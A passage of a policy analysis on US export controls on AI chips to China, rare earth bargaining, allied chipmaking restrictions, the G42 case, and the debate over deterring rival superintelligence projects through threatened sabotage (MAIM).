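The clearest change is in who buys Chinese chips. Chinese AI companies used to prefer Nvidia's faster processors and better software, which left domestic designers with few demanding customers to learn from. HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors* reports that Tencent and Alibaba have told investors AI labs must rely more on local chips. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself. Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl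 Nvidie klesá* cites estimates by the research firm IDC that Nvidia has 34% of the Chinese market and Huawei 28%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company's share in China is zero. He may have meant new sales inside the country, while IDC may have used an earlier period or included other sales channels.

Beijing has also discouraged purchases from Nvidia even when Washington allowed them. In November 2025, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. A year later it reported that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large shipments to the mainland, according to Tehran Times' *Jensen Huang's exit leaves a much bigger story unexplained*. The push for Chinese chips continued after Washington relaxed the controls, which suggests that the controls were not the only reason for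 it. But Chinese leaders may have learned from the shortages not to rely on an American supplier, in which case the controls would still influence them after being removed.

China's government wanted its own chip industry anyway, and the controls brought that industry customers and made its funding easier to justify, but they have not improved its equipment. Chinese factories still need lithography machines to fill their orders, so higher demand speeds up substitution much less than in an industry with easier technology.

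### Exporters and allies

Suppliers' support for controls depends on how much they lose from them. Customers with headquarters in China brought Nvidia $7.9 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, or about 8% of its revenue. The benefits of a control are spread across a whole country and hard to measure, whereas Nvidia can calculate its losses every quarter and has a strong reason to lobby against the control. Observer reports that Huang helped to reverse the 2025 ban on chip sales to China. He argued that China should remain dependent on American technology. That works only if the Chinese government lets its companies buy the chips, which in late 2026 it mostly does not.

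Lobbying can quickly lose its influence. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. The Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed over possible chip smuggling, which the company denies. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid spy scandal* reports that lawmakers from both parties called for tougher controls, and the department announced its rule on rented compute four days after he resigned. *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) reports that by 1 December he was chief executive again and facing questions from Congress. A policy that can tighten this quickly because of a scandal could loosen again once public attention fades.

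Allied governments face similar pressure from their own exporters. During the Cold War, the Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding minerals such as gallium and germanium.

In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment along the lines of the American rules. They signed no public agreement and avoided naming China as the target. A former American official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress". Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, calls the deal a political success and partly credits the goodwill Washington had earned by working with its allies on Russia. But she notes that both countries left out some American controls, such as the one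 that stops citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories. Japan also resisted limits on chemicals, which it sells to China in large quantities. Because the American rules came first, Chinese companies had months to stockpile equipment before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect.

Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days, extendable by 90, to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the Commerce Department could apply American rules to foreign machines containing American technology. The bill also covers repairs and software updates at certain Chinese factories. ASML's finance chief says a full ban on servicing would cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).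 A week later, the Dutch foreign minister told reporters in Beijing that he was working to stop the bill from passing, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

Washington's reversals have made its pressure on allies harder to justify. Dutch critics point out that the United States wants ASML to give up sales in China while letting Nvidia sell advanced chips there in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Allied governments that accept losses for a common policy will feel foolish if Washington then gives up the policy in a deal. ASML could also face heavy Chinese penalties for complying with US demands, under decrees China adopted in 2026 against foreign companies that break contracts to follow another country's sanctions.

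Taiwan has less room to refuse, since it depends on the United States for protection and its factories use American equipment. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, when new American rules required it to, but its compliance did not prevent Huawei from later obtaining TSMC-made dies through another company. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list. Taiwan also worries about provoking China, and TSMC still runs a factory there. Washington had exempted that factory from its equipment rules, but it cancelled the waiver in 2025 and then replaced it with a licence that needs renewing each year, so TSMC cannot be sure more than a year ahead what it may ship to the plant.

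These governments might accept a formal body like CoCom, whose decisions bind all members at the same time. Rogowsky favours an alliance with common lists and shared licence data, partly because slow coordination gives Chinese companies time to stockpile. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it, because countries that depend on trade with China would have to choose a side publicly, and some would refuse. The equipment stockpiles support Rogowsky's point about timing. But the Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act suggests that Lind and Mastanduno are right about political resistance, so quiet agreements with a common starting date look more achievable than a new organisation.

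Allies have resisted being forced to comply before. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that also bound European companies, and European governments told those companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their Soviet contracts. The Dutch government might hesitate to defy the United States in this way, since ASML's machines contain American parts, but companies can remove such parts over time. American satellite makers' share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005, after strict export rules encouraged foreign firms to design American components out of their products.

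### Delay, lasting gap or faster substitute?

Epoch's projections help show how long the gap in chip production could last. The table includes only the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. The 2030 row is based on Epoch's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production and the assumption that Nvidia's output keeps doubling each year after 2028.

| Year | Huawei (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's advantage |
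|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.12 million | 23 million | nearly 200 to 1 |
| 2028 | 1 million | nearly 100 million | about 100 to 1 |
| 2030 | 12–18 million | 400 million | 22–33 to 1 |

The gap should therefore last beyond 2030, even if China's memory makers do very well. It may hurt China most in 2027, when the stockpiles are gone and CXMT is still expanding. After that it should narrow, and a Chinese lithography machine in the early 2030s would narrow it faster. China's real position is better than these figures show because it also has slower memory, other Chinese designers and smuggled parts, but these would have to increase its output many times over to change the conclusion.

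The gap between models should remain much smaller than this as long as Chinese developers can also use foreign chips. If they lose access to most of those chips, they will depend far more on what Huawei and SMIC can produce.

Lind and Mastanduno suggest that the controls may even speed up China's technological progress in the long run. They cite Huawei's Mate 60 phone and DeepSeek's R1 as signs of how well Chinese firms adapt. But Huawei had still not caught up by late 2025, when its most advanced phone processor performed about as well as that of a leading Android phone from three years earlier, according to a SemiAnalysis assessment cited by Lee. Without the controls, SMIC might well have had EUV machines by then.

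The controls have probably delayed China's access to large amounts of compute by several years and brought forward the date when China no longer needs American suppliers. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on when a lead matters most. The delay is most useful to a government that expects the most dangerous AI systems before about 2030. If the government instead expects a rivalry lasting decades, the controls use up leverage it may want later. How quickly that leverage runs out will depend largely on Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

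## Can chip controls be traded for concessions?

A government can offer to lift an export control in return for a concession. In 2025 and 2026 the United States relaxed several technology controls on China during wider negotiations in which it sought rare earths, soybean orders and calmer trade relations. There is no public record of the United States offering China chips in return for a limit on Chinese AI.

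### What has Washington asked for?

President Biden's officials said the controls were not negotiable. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters in Beijing in August 2023 that she had refused a Chinese request to ease them because the United States did not negotiate over national security. President Trump's officials have been willing to bargain, but over other matters. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they wanted Beijing to buy more farm goods, make rare earths easier to obtain and release two detained Americans.

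The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 chip contains the closest thing to a demand about AI. Chinese buyers must keep the chips out of military use, and a supplier may send China no more than half the volume of a chip that it sells in the United States. These conditions apply only to particular sales, and a buyer that accepts them can still train as large a model as its chips allow.

The United States and China have discussed the risks of AI separately from chip controls. In International Business Times Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Nothing public suggests that Trump offered chips for this promise, or that Xi asked for them.

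### From the H20 ban to the H20 sale

The table shows what each side conceded at each step.

| Step | American concession | Chinese concession |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | Restored sales of chip design software; allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 | Approved more rare earth exports |
| Busan truce, October–November 2025 | Suspended new restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies; cut tariffs by 10 percentage points | Suspended its newest rare earth controls and a ban on three other minerals; promised to buy soybeans |
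| December 2025 | Cleared the H200 for sale | None announced |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Two more months of truce; a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade | The same |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | Put off some tougher chip limits, but restricted rented compute | Kept the minerals ban suspended for two more months |

In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them. A few days later the United States required a licence for the H20, the slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China. China makes about nine-tenths of the world's rare earth magnets, which go into car motors, missiles and many other machines. In May, Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets.

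Negotiators agreed in Geneva that month to lower tariffs, but American officials complained that the magnets were still not arriving. The United States then stopped sales of chip design software and some aircraft engine parts to China. After more talks in London in June, it restored these sales and China approved more magnet exports. The new controls had given Washington something to trade for magnets a few weeks later.

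In July, Nvidia announced that the government would let it sell the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the agreement over magnets. If he was right, China had withheld minerals and so forced the United States to relax a control on AI chips. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump a few days earlier to argue for the sales. Lutnick also said on television that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology while keeping the best chips from them. Either of these could also explain the decision, so it is hard to say how much the minerals contributed.

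In August, Trump added a condition that Nvidia pay the US government 15% of its H20 revenue. By then, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the chip contained security flaws, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it. Although the United States was again allowing sales, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s between August and October, compared with $4.6 billion worth in the three months that ended just after the ban.

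### The October controls and the Busan truce

On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to any company at least half-owned by companies already on it. China responded on 9 October by announcing that it would require licences for five more rare earths and, from 1 December, for foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Chinese officials would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips or developing AI with possible military uses. A German supplier might therefore have needed Beijing's permission to sell a part to an American chip factory. The United States had long applied similar controls to foreign goods that contained American technology.

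Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November. On 30 October he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and each side suspended its newest measures for a year. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : Washington met en garde ses entreprises contre des risques « accrus »* (2026), Trump also reduced the overall tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, and China agreed to resume buying soybeans and to keep exporting rare earths.

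Neither side clearly won. Compared with mid-September, China faced lower tariffs. The United States had regained a soybean customer, and could again buy gallium, germanium and antimony from China, which had suspended its December 2024 ban on those sales. China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist, notes in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on mineral exports for American military use also remain in force. China could therefore slow its deliveries again without formally ending the truce.

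### The H200: a concession that Beijing mostly declined

In December 2025 Trump cleared the H200 chip for sale to China. It calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. He said Xi had responded positively, but announced nothing that China would do in return. The US government was to receive 25% of the proceeds. Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, it collects this share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for testing, before they go on to China.

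That price is low if the aim is to keep a lead in AI. The Commerce Department had licensed 879,000 H200s and similar chips by May 2026. At about $27,000 each, they would have brought the government about $6 billion, or 0.1% of its annual revenue. By the estimate in the chip section, they would also have moved China's total compute forward by about three months. The United States would therefore have received about $2 billion for each month of lead it gave up.

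Few of the chips arrived. Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang* quotes Bessent as blaming "a paucity of orders from the Chinese". But the licence applications were for much larger quantities, which suggests that Chinese companies wanted more than their government let them buy. China gave up nothing in exchange for the offer, which it mostly declined, and the offer made it harder for American officials to claim that such chips were too dangerous to sell.

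### A new rule on the way to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Xi visited Washington in September. Kok and Lim report in *Why the Trump-Xi summit in Washington could be considered a win* (2026) that the September meeting brought no major breakthrough on semiconductor controls. *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (The National, 2026) reports that the meeting did extend the truce, due to expire on 10 November, by two months.

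On 16 November, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit, the Commerce Department announced its rule against Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi. A government that wanted to trade the rule for a concession would have threatened it first and said what it wanted in return. Instead, the rule came out of the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed, during a public quarrel in which Bessent accused the Commerce Department of moving too slowly. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes the Taiwanese scholar James Chen, who sees the dispute as more of a power struggle inside the administration than a confrontation with China.

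Trump did hold off on other limits. He told reporters that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". He also told Fox News that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. That would be a smaller concession than selling them now, because chips lose bargaining value as they age, and China would have less reason to offer something in return.

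The summit settled little. Trump and Xi agreed to prepare an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase from their May meeting. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese account of the talks did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls. China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026 but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods. Its rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war, and both Americans were still in detention. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said China had learned to keep its promises gradually to avoid giving everything away at once.

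Both governments then took steps to protect the truce. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* reports that Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were needed. Four days later China extended the suspension of its minerals ban until 27 January 2027.

But the following week the United States proposed 20% tariffs on a large share of Chinese exports, and the rate could reach 40% if talks failed, according to Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China* (2026). On 30 November China announced that exporters of advanced humanoid robots would need licences from 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes this as retaliation for American restrictions on foreign robots. It puts China's share of humanoid robot shipments at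 97%, so the licensing rule could give China more leverage.

The truce was still in force at the start of December. It expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two sides renew it, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### Did China's rare earth controls coerce Washington?

China's October 2025 controls are a better example of coercion than most American chip controls. China's commerce ministry blamed the new American restrictions and told Washington to correct them. The controls were due to start in November and December, which gave Washington deadlines. The magnet shortage that spring had shown that China could do serious damage within weeks, and China's offer to buy soybeans again gave Trump a benefit to point to at home. China therefore largely had three of the four things on Jakobsen's list (a deadline, a reward and a believable threat of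 quick harm).

The fourth, assurance, was also easier for China to provide than it is for the United States. China's mines and magnet factories earn money from exports, so Beijing has a reason to resume sales once it has what it wants. A government that blocks chip sales because it fears Chinese AI has no such reason.

In George's terms, China made a Type B demand, to undo an action already taken, and Washington complied. The demand (V in the first section's inequality) was small, since the subsidiaries rule was a month old and mainly closed a loophole. The threatened punishment (K) was large, so a target would comply even if it had some doubts about the promise. The case also fits Drezner's argument that the threat is often enough, because most of the October controls had not taken effect when China suspended them.

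The success is less impressive because Trump's threat of a 100% tariff put pressure on China too, so each government could say the other had backed down. The American concession is also temporary, and the United States can bring the rule back when the truce ends.

China failed when it sought a larger concession. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China imposed the December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony in retaliation for tighter American chip controls. Those controls, which included the ban on fast memory, are still in place. The minerals ban failed even though China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, because manufacturers need only small amounts and can obtain some through third countries. The memory ban is also central to American policy, whereas the subsidiaries rule was a minor addition.

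The threat of another rare earth cut-off did not prevent the November 2026 rule, but it may help to explain why Trump put off tougher controls. He might also have done so simply to please his host.

China has to be careful as well. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia García-Herrero says Beijing needs to avoid reimposing rare earth controls because doing so would wreck the truce. If China stopped selling rare earths, it would also lose its main means of preventing further American measures, at least until it agreed to resume sales.

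### Why using a chokepoint weakens it

Both countries are exploiting what the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call weaponized interdependence, in their 2019 article of that name. Trade, finance and data move through networks, and many networks have a few hubs that almost everyone uses. A government with legal power over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information about what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

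Their best-known example is SWIFT, a messaging system in Belgium that banks use to arrange international payments. After September 2001 the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace money going to terrorists. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure, which made it much harder for Iran to collect payment for its oil.

To win concessions with a dominant share of a market, a government also needs laws and officials that can control the companies that hold it. China had dominated rare earths for decades when it cut off exports to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat, but it did so informally and denied it. By 2025 it had an export control law and a licensing office. Its officials could ask foreign buyers what they made and who their customers were, so China gained information even from the sales it approved.

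American chip controls could also become a more useful source of information. Chatham House describes a bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, that would make companies verify that exported AI chips stay where they are licensed to be. A record of where chips are would help any future agreement to limit compute, because neither side would have to rely only on the other's word.

Cutting a country off gives it a reason to find another supplier. Suppose a country would lose 100 in a cut-off, but could spend 30 on a second source that would reduce the loss to 20. The second source saves 80 if the cut-off happens, so it is worth building if the chance of a cut-off is above 30/80, or 37.5%. A country that puts the chance at 10% will not build it. After one cut-off, it may raise its estimate to 50% and start building. Once the second source is ready, K in the inequality falls from 100 to 20,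 and the same threat can secure only much smaller concessions.

Japan reacted in this way after 2010. It invested in an Australian rare earth producer, recycled more and used less, and China's share of its rare earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade or so. That is a substantial reduction, but it also shows that a chokepoint can last for years after everyone has seen it used. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. China is responding in the same way, on a larger scale, by seeking substitutes for American chips.

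Mines, refineries and magnet factories are easier to build than machines for printing advanced chips. China's leverage from common magnets may therefore fade before American and Dutch leverage from chipmaking equipment does, though some of the scarcer rare earths will take longer to replace. This gives China a reason to bargain with its minerals fairly soon, which may partly explain why it has used them so readily since 2025.

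### Beijing's complaint of "economic coercion"

China's government describes the American controls as coercion. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the November rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. He also accused the United States of interfering in China's trade with other countries.

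As applied to China, the rule is denial rather than coercion in the sense used here, because Chinese companies cannot escape it by changing their behaviour. But Guo has a point about the other countries. The rule requires a licence for American chips going to a foreign data centre that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The data centre can avoid this requirement by turning those customers away, although one in Malaysia or the four other countries named in the rule will usually need a licence for new chips anyway. The United States is therefore using a threat to make a foreign company do something it could refuse to do, in a country that has no quarrel with China.

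China does the same to foreign companies. The October 2025 rare earth rule would have applied to goods made and sold entirely outside China. Since April 2026 China has adopted six decrees that, according to the American government, expose foreign companies to seizures, sanctions and travel bans for obeying American law. American officials published a warning about the decrees on the day China announced the robot controls.

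Beijing also argues that the November rule broke a promise. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between Trump and Xi, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). American officials see the rule as closing a gap in existing controls. Bessent thought it made little sense to ban sales of chips that Chinese companies could rent. The published terms of the truce do not settle the dispute, because they suspended particular measures and did not clearly forbid new ones.

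This disagreement weakens later American offers. If Chinese officials believe they made concessions in exchange for restraint and got a new control instead, they will trust the next promise less. Bessent's statement that no more controls are needed may reassure them a little, but Congress can pass its own. Democrats won both houses in the elections of 3 November, and lawmakers in both parties want tighter limits. CNA quotes an analyst who considers the MATCH Act, the bill on chipmaking equipment, a red line for Beijing. Pauly's problem of several coercers, in which satisfying one does not bind the others, therefore also arises within the American government.

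### Can a government sell a security control?

Denying China chips conflicts with using them to bargain. If a government believes the chips would give China a dangerous advantage, it should refuse to sell them in exchange for soybean purchases, and China should doubt any offer to do so. If the government sells them anyway, it is no longer denying them, and it cannot take them back when China stops buying soybeans.

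A trade can still make sense if the concession is worth more to the United States than the harm the chips do. Suppose a shipment of chips is worth 50 to China and harms American security by 50. A promise of farm purchases might be a loss of 5 to China and a gain of 10 to the United States. A president who counted the full harm would refuse this trade, but one who cared mostly about votes in farm states, and put the harm at 5, would accept it. China would gladly accept too. This may be why the bargaining has produced agreements about farm goods.

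A limit on dangerous AI might fit the dilemma better. Suppose it would cost China 40 and be worth 70 to the United States. Both sides would gain by trading the chips for the limit. But if American officials thought there was only a 60% chance that China would comply, the limit would be worth 42 to them, less than the harm of 50 from trading the chips. They would need to be more than 71% sure of compliance. Soybean deliveries are easy to count, but the trade that would justify giving up a security control is also the one that most needs inspection.

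The order of delivery also matters. An H200 keeps working for years after the sale, while China can stop approving rare earth shipments next month. If the United States delivers its chips first, it loses its leverage and still depends on Chinese goodwill. Delivering the chips in small instalments would help, and Shen's remark suggests that Beijing already delivers its own concessions this way. Renting out compute would work better, because the owner can cut off a customer within a day. A government that wanted leverage might therefore license Chinese companies to rent chips in monitored data centres abroad before it let them own any. The United States has done roughly the opposite, approving H200 sales while restricting rentals.

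Supporters of managed sales, including Huang and Lutnick, believe that a total ban would use up leverage at once, while a steady supply of second-best chips can preserve it. They argue that Chinese developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips will find it hard to switch, that Chinese purchases pay for Nvidia's research, and that Huawei loses customers who would help it to improve. Bessent expressed a milder version of this view when he said "We don't want to decouple. We just need to de-risk".

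Beijing's resistance to the H20 and H200 suggests that it recognises the risk of depending on American chips. The argument for selling chips to gain leverage also requires a plan for using that leverage. If Washington never intends to threaten a cutoff to win a specific concession, China's dependence will bring the United States little beyond revenue.

Opponents, such as the Institute for Progress, answer that selling compute adds to China's AI capability immediately, while the leverage is hypothetical. The H200 licences support their case. They would have added a great deal to China's supply, and their only limit on the models buyers could train was a ban on military use. But a permanent refusal to sell would give China no reason to offer concessions in return for chips.

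Chatham House criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with. It says the resulting policy changes make it hard for allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. The Dutch critics who compare ASML's treatment with Nvidia's make much the same complaint.

The experience of 2025–26 favours keeping controls meant to deny chips separate from those used for bargaining. A government could decide which chips it would withhold whatever it was offered, say so, and bargain only over the rest. Bessent's "very firm line" at the H200 sounds like such a policy, but the line was at the H20 in the summer of 2025 and below it that spring, so China has good reason to expect it to move again.

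### G42: compliance by a partner

The United States has used access to chips to change the behaviour of a foreign AI company. G42 is the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser. G42 had used equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, and American officials feared that it could pass American technology to China. In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the Emirates. In January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42.

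The demand was that G42 choose a side by removing Chinese equipment from its systems, selling its Chinese investments and protecting American technology from other users. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023 that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. Two months later, the company said it had sold its Chinese investments.

G42's reward was large. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are far better than any the department lets China have.

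G42's promises were stronger than the checks on them. G42 and Microsoft signed a binding security agreement, which they had worked out with both governments. If G42 broke it, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. This left much of the enforcement to Microsoft, a private company that had invested in G42. The Commerce Department added security and reporting requirements to its later licences. But some of G42's separation from China may have been only formal. Press reports in 2024 said that the fund holding its Chinese investments had moved to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi company under Sheikh Tahnoun. The removal of Huawei equipment was easier to check, because inspectors could see whether it had gone.

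G42 still had strong reasons to comply. It could replace Huawei's equipment with better American products, so V was small. Losing access to Nvidia's chips would have ruined its plans, so K was large. It also had little reason to fear punishment after complying, because the United States wanted the Emirates as a partner and had no interest in holding back their AI programme. Like ZTE, G42 could meet the demand and stay in business, and it ended up larger than before.

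The same offer would make no sense for China. Washington rewarded G42 by helping it build more AI, which American officials accepted because they worried more about the company's ties to China than about its models. With a Chinese developer they worry about the models, so the same reward would add to the danger they want to reduce. They would have to offer something China values that does not strengthen its AI programme, such as lower tariffs, or trust inspections enough to sell it chips with limits on their use.

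## Can threats make a rival stop short of a dangerous threshold?

Before Washington could trade chips for limits on Chinese AI, the two governments would have to agree where dangerous AI begins, and they would face the same question if one of them relied on threats. George's Type A demand is for the rival to stop before it reaches that point, while deterrence is meant to keep it from starting. Stopping or not starting should be easier for the rival than giving up a system it already uses. But a demand to stop is still a very large one if the rival believes that crossing the threshold first would decide the contest.

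### What Mutual Assured AI Malfunction threatens

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for such a threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which an attacker can expect devastating retaliation.

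Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole possession of it could develop overwhelming weapons, perhaps including ways to find its rivals' nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. A state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Other states therefore have reason to fear a rival's attempt to build it, whether or not the rival keeps control, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project in time.

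The clearest trigger described in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. Its example is an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

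They propose a ladder of responses:

1. spying on the project
2. covert sabotage that slows it or spoils its results
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

Each step is more dangerous than the last, so a government can show growing alarm and give its rival time to back down.

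*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat is believable because a large AI project is hard to protect. Data centres above ground can't withstand modern missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and adding more chips later would be very difficult. Insiders and hackers could still get in. The paper therefore claims that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position and that they need only recognise it. It also opposes an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, predicting that China would try to stop it. Under MAIM, each side would leave its AI projects vulnerable to attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles when they limited missile defences in 1972.

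*Superintelligence Strategy* gives chip controls a narrower role than American policy does. It calls on governments to track AI chips and stop smuggling, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and small pariah states, which may not respond to threats as a superpower would. Using controls to hold back China could undermine MAIM, because a wider gap with the United States gives China a stronger motive for sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, warns that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting the leader. On the other hand, a rival with fewer chips takes longer to reach the threshold, which leaves more time to negotiate.

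### Where is the line?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and it agrees that states will try to stop a rival from building one. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) concludes that the plan falls short on most of seven conditions for deterrence.

| Condition | How MAIM fares, in MIRI's view |
|---|---|
| The rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the line | Doubtful, because AI research becomes automated gradually |
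| The deterrer can see a violation | Poorly |
| The deterrer can state the line clearly | Poorly, since the plan offers examples rather than a definition |
| The deterrer is able to carry out the threat | Partly; sabotage probably delays a project without ending it |
| The deterrer is willing to | Uncertain for open attacks, though the ladder may help |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | Doubtful if the gain could be world dominance |
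| The target weighs costs and benefits | Uncertain, since fear could make leaders cautious or reckless |

The threshold is hard to enforce partly because AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts this with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. A developer can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. AI already helps people write code and run experiments, and the shift from assisted to automated research won't happen on a particular day. MIRI adds that people can improve a model considerably after training it, so even a good test may understate its capabilities.

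Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help would be a clear enough line. They also argue that vague lines can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. Governments could make a vague line clearer through regular talks.

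This comparison is limited because an AI company could cross a vague line by accident in the course of its ordinary work, whereas a country doesn't black out another's power grid by accident. Vagueness also weakens the assurance that a target won't be punished if it complies, because a target that doesn't know where the line is may expect punishment even when it tries to stay below it.

MIRI would set the threshold at an earlier point that outsiders can see more easily, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the number of chips in a data centre. This would make the demand easier to enforce but harder to accept, because a threshold based on chips would also hold back medical research, business software and much else, while one at automated research would leave almost all present uses of AI alone. Negotiators would probably have to settle for a threshold that holds back some useful work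 and is not very easy to check.

### Can the rival hide its work or repair the damage?

A government needs information before it can enforce any limit. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations that it can detect only with those inspections. The state could threaten ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI instead, but that would be far more hostile. Spies already give governments some information, so the problem is only partial.

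A rival may also have too little time to respond. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, warns that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this would take months or years, and that inspections would let governments agree on earlier red lines with a wider margin.

Even a government that sees a violation may not be able to stop it. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to rebuild, move to other sites, spread their work over several data centres or hide it underground. MIRI points out that developers whose model is sabotaged can go back to an earlier version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In role-playing exercises about an AI race, the American and Chinese sides have commonly sabotaged each other, which slowed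 both but stopped neither. Abecassis admits that the sample of exercises is small.

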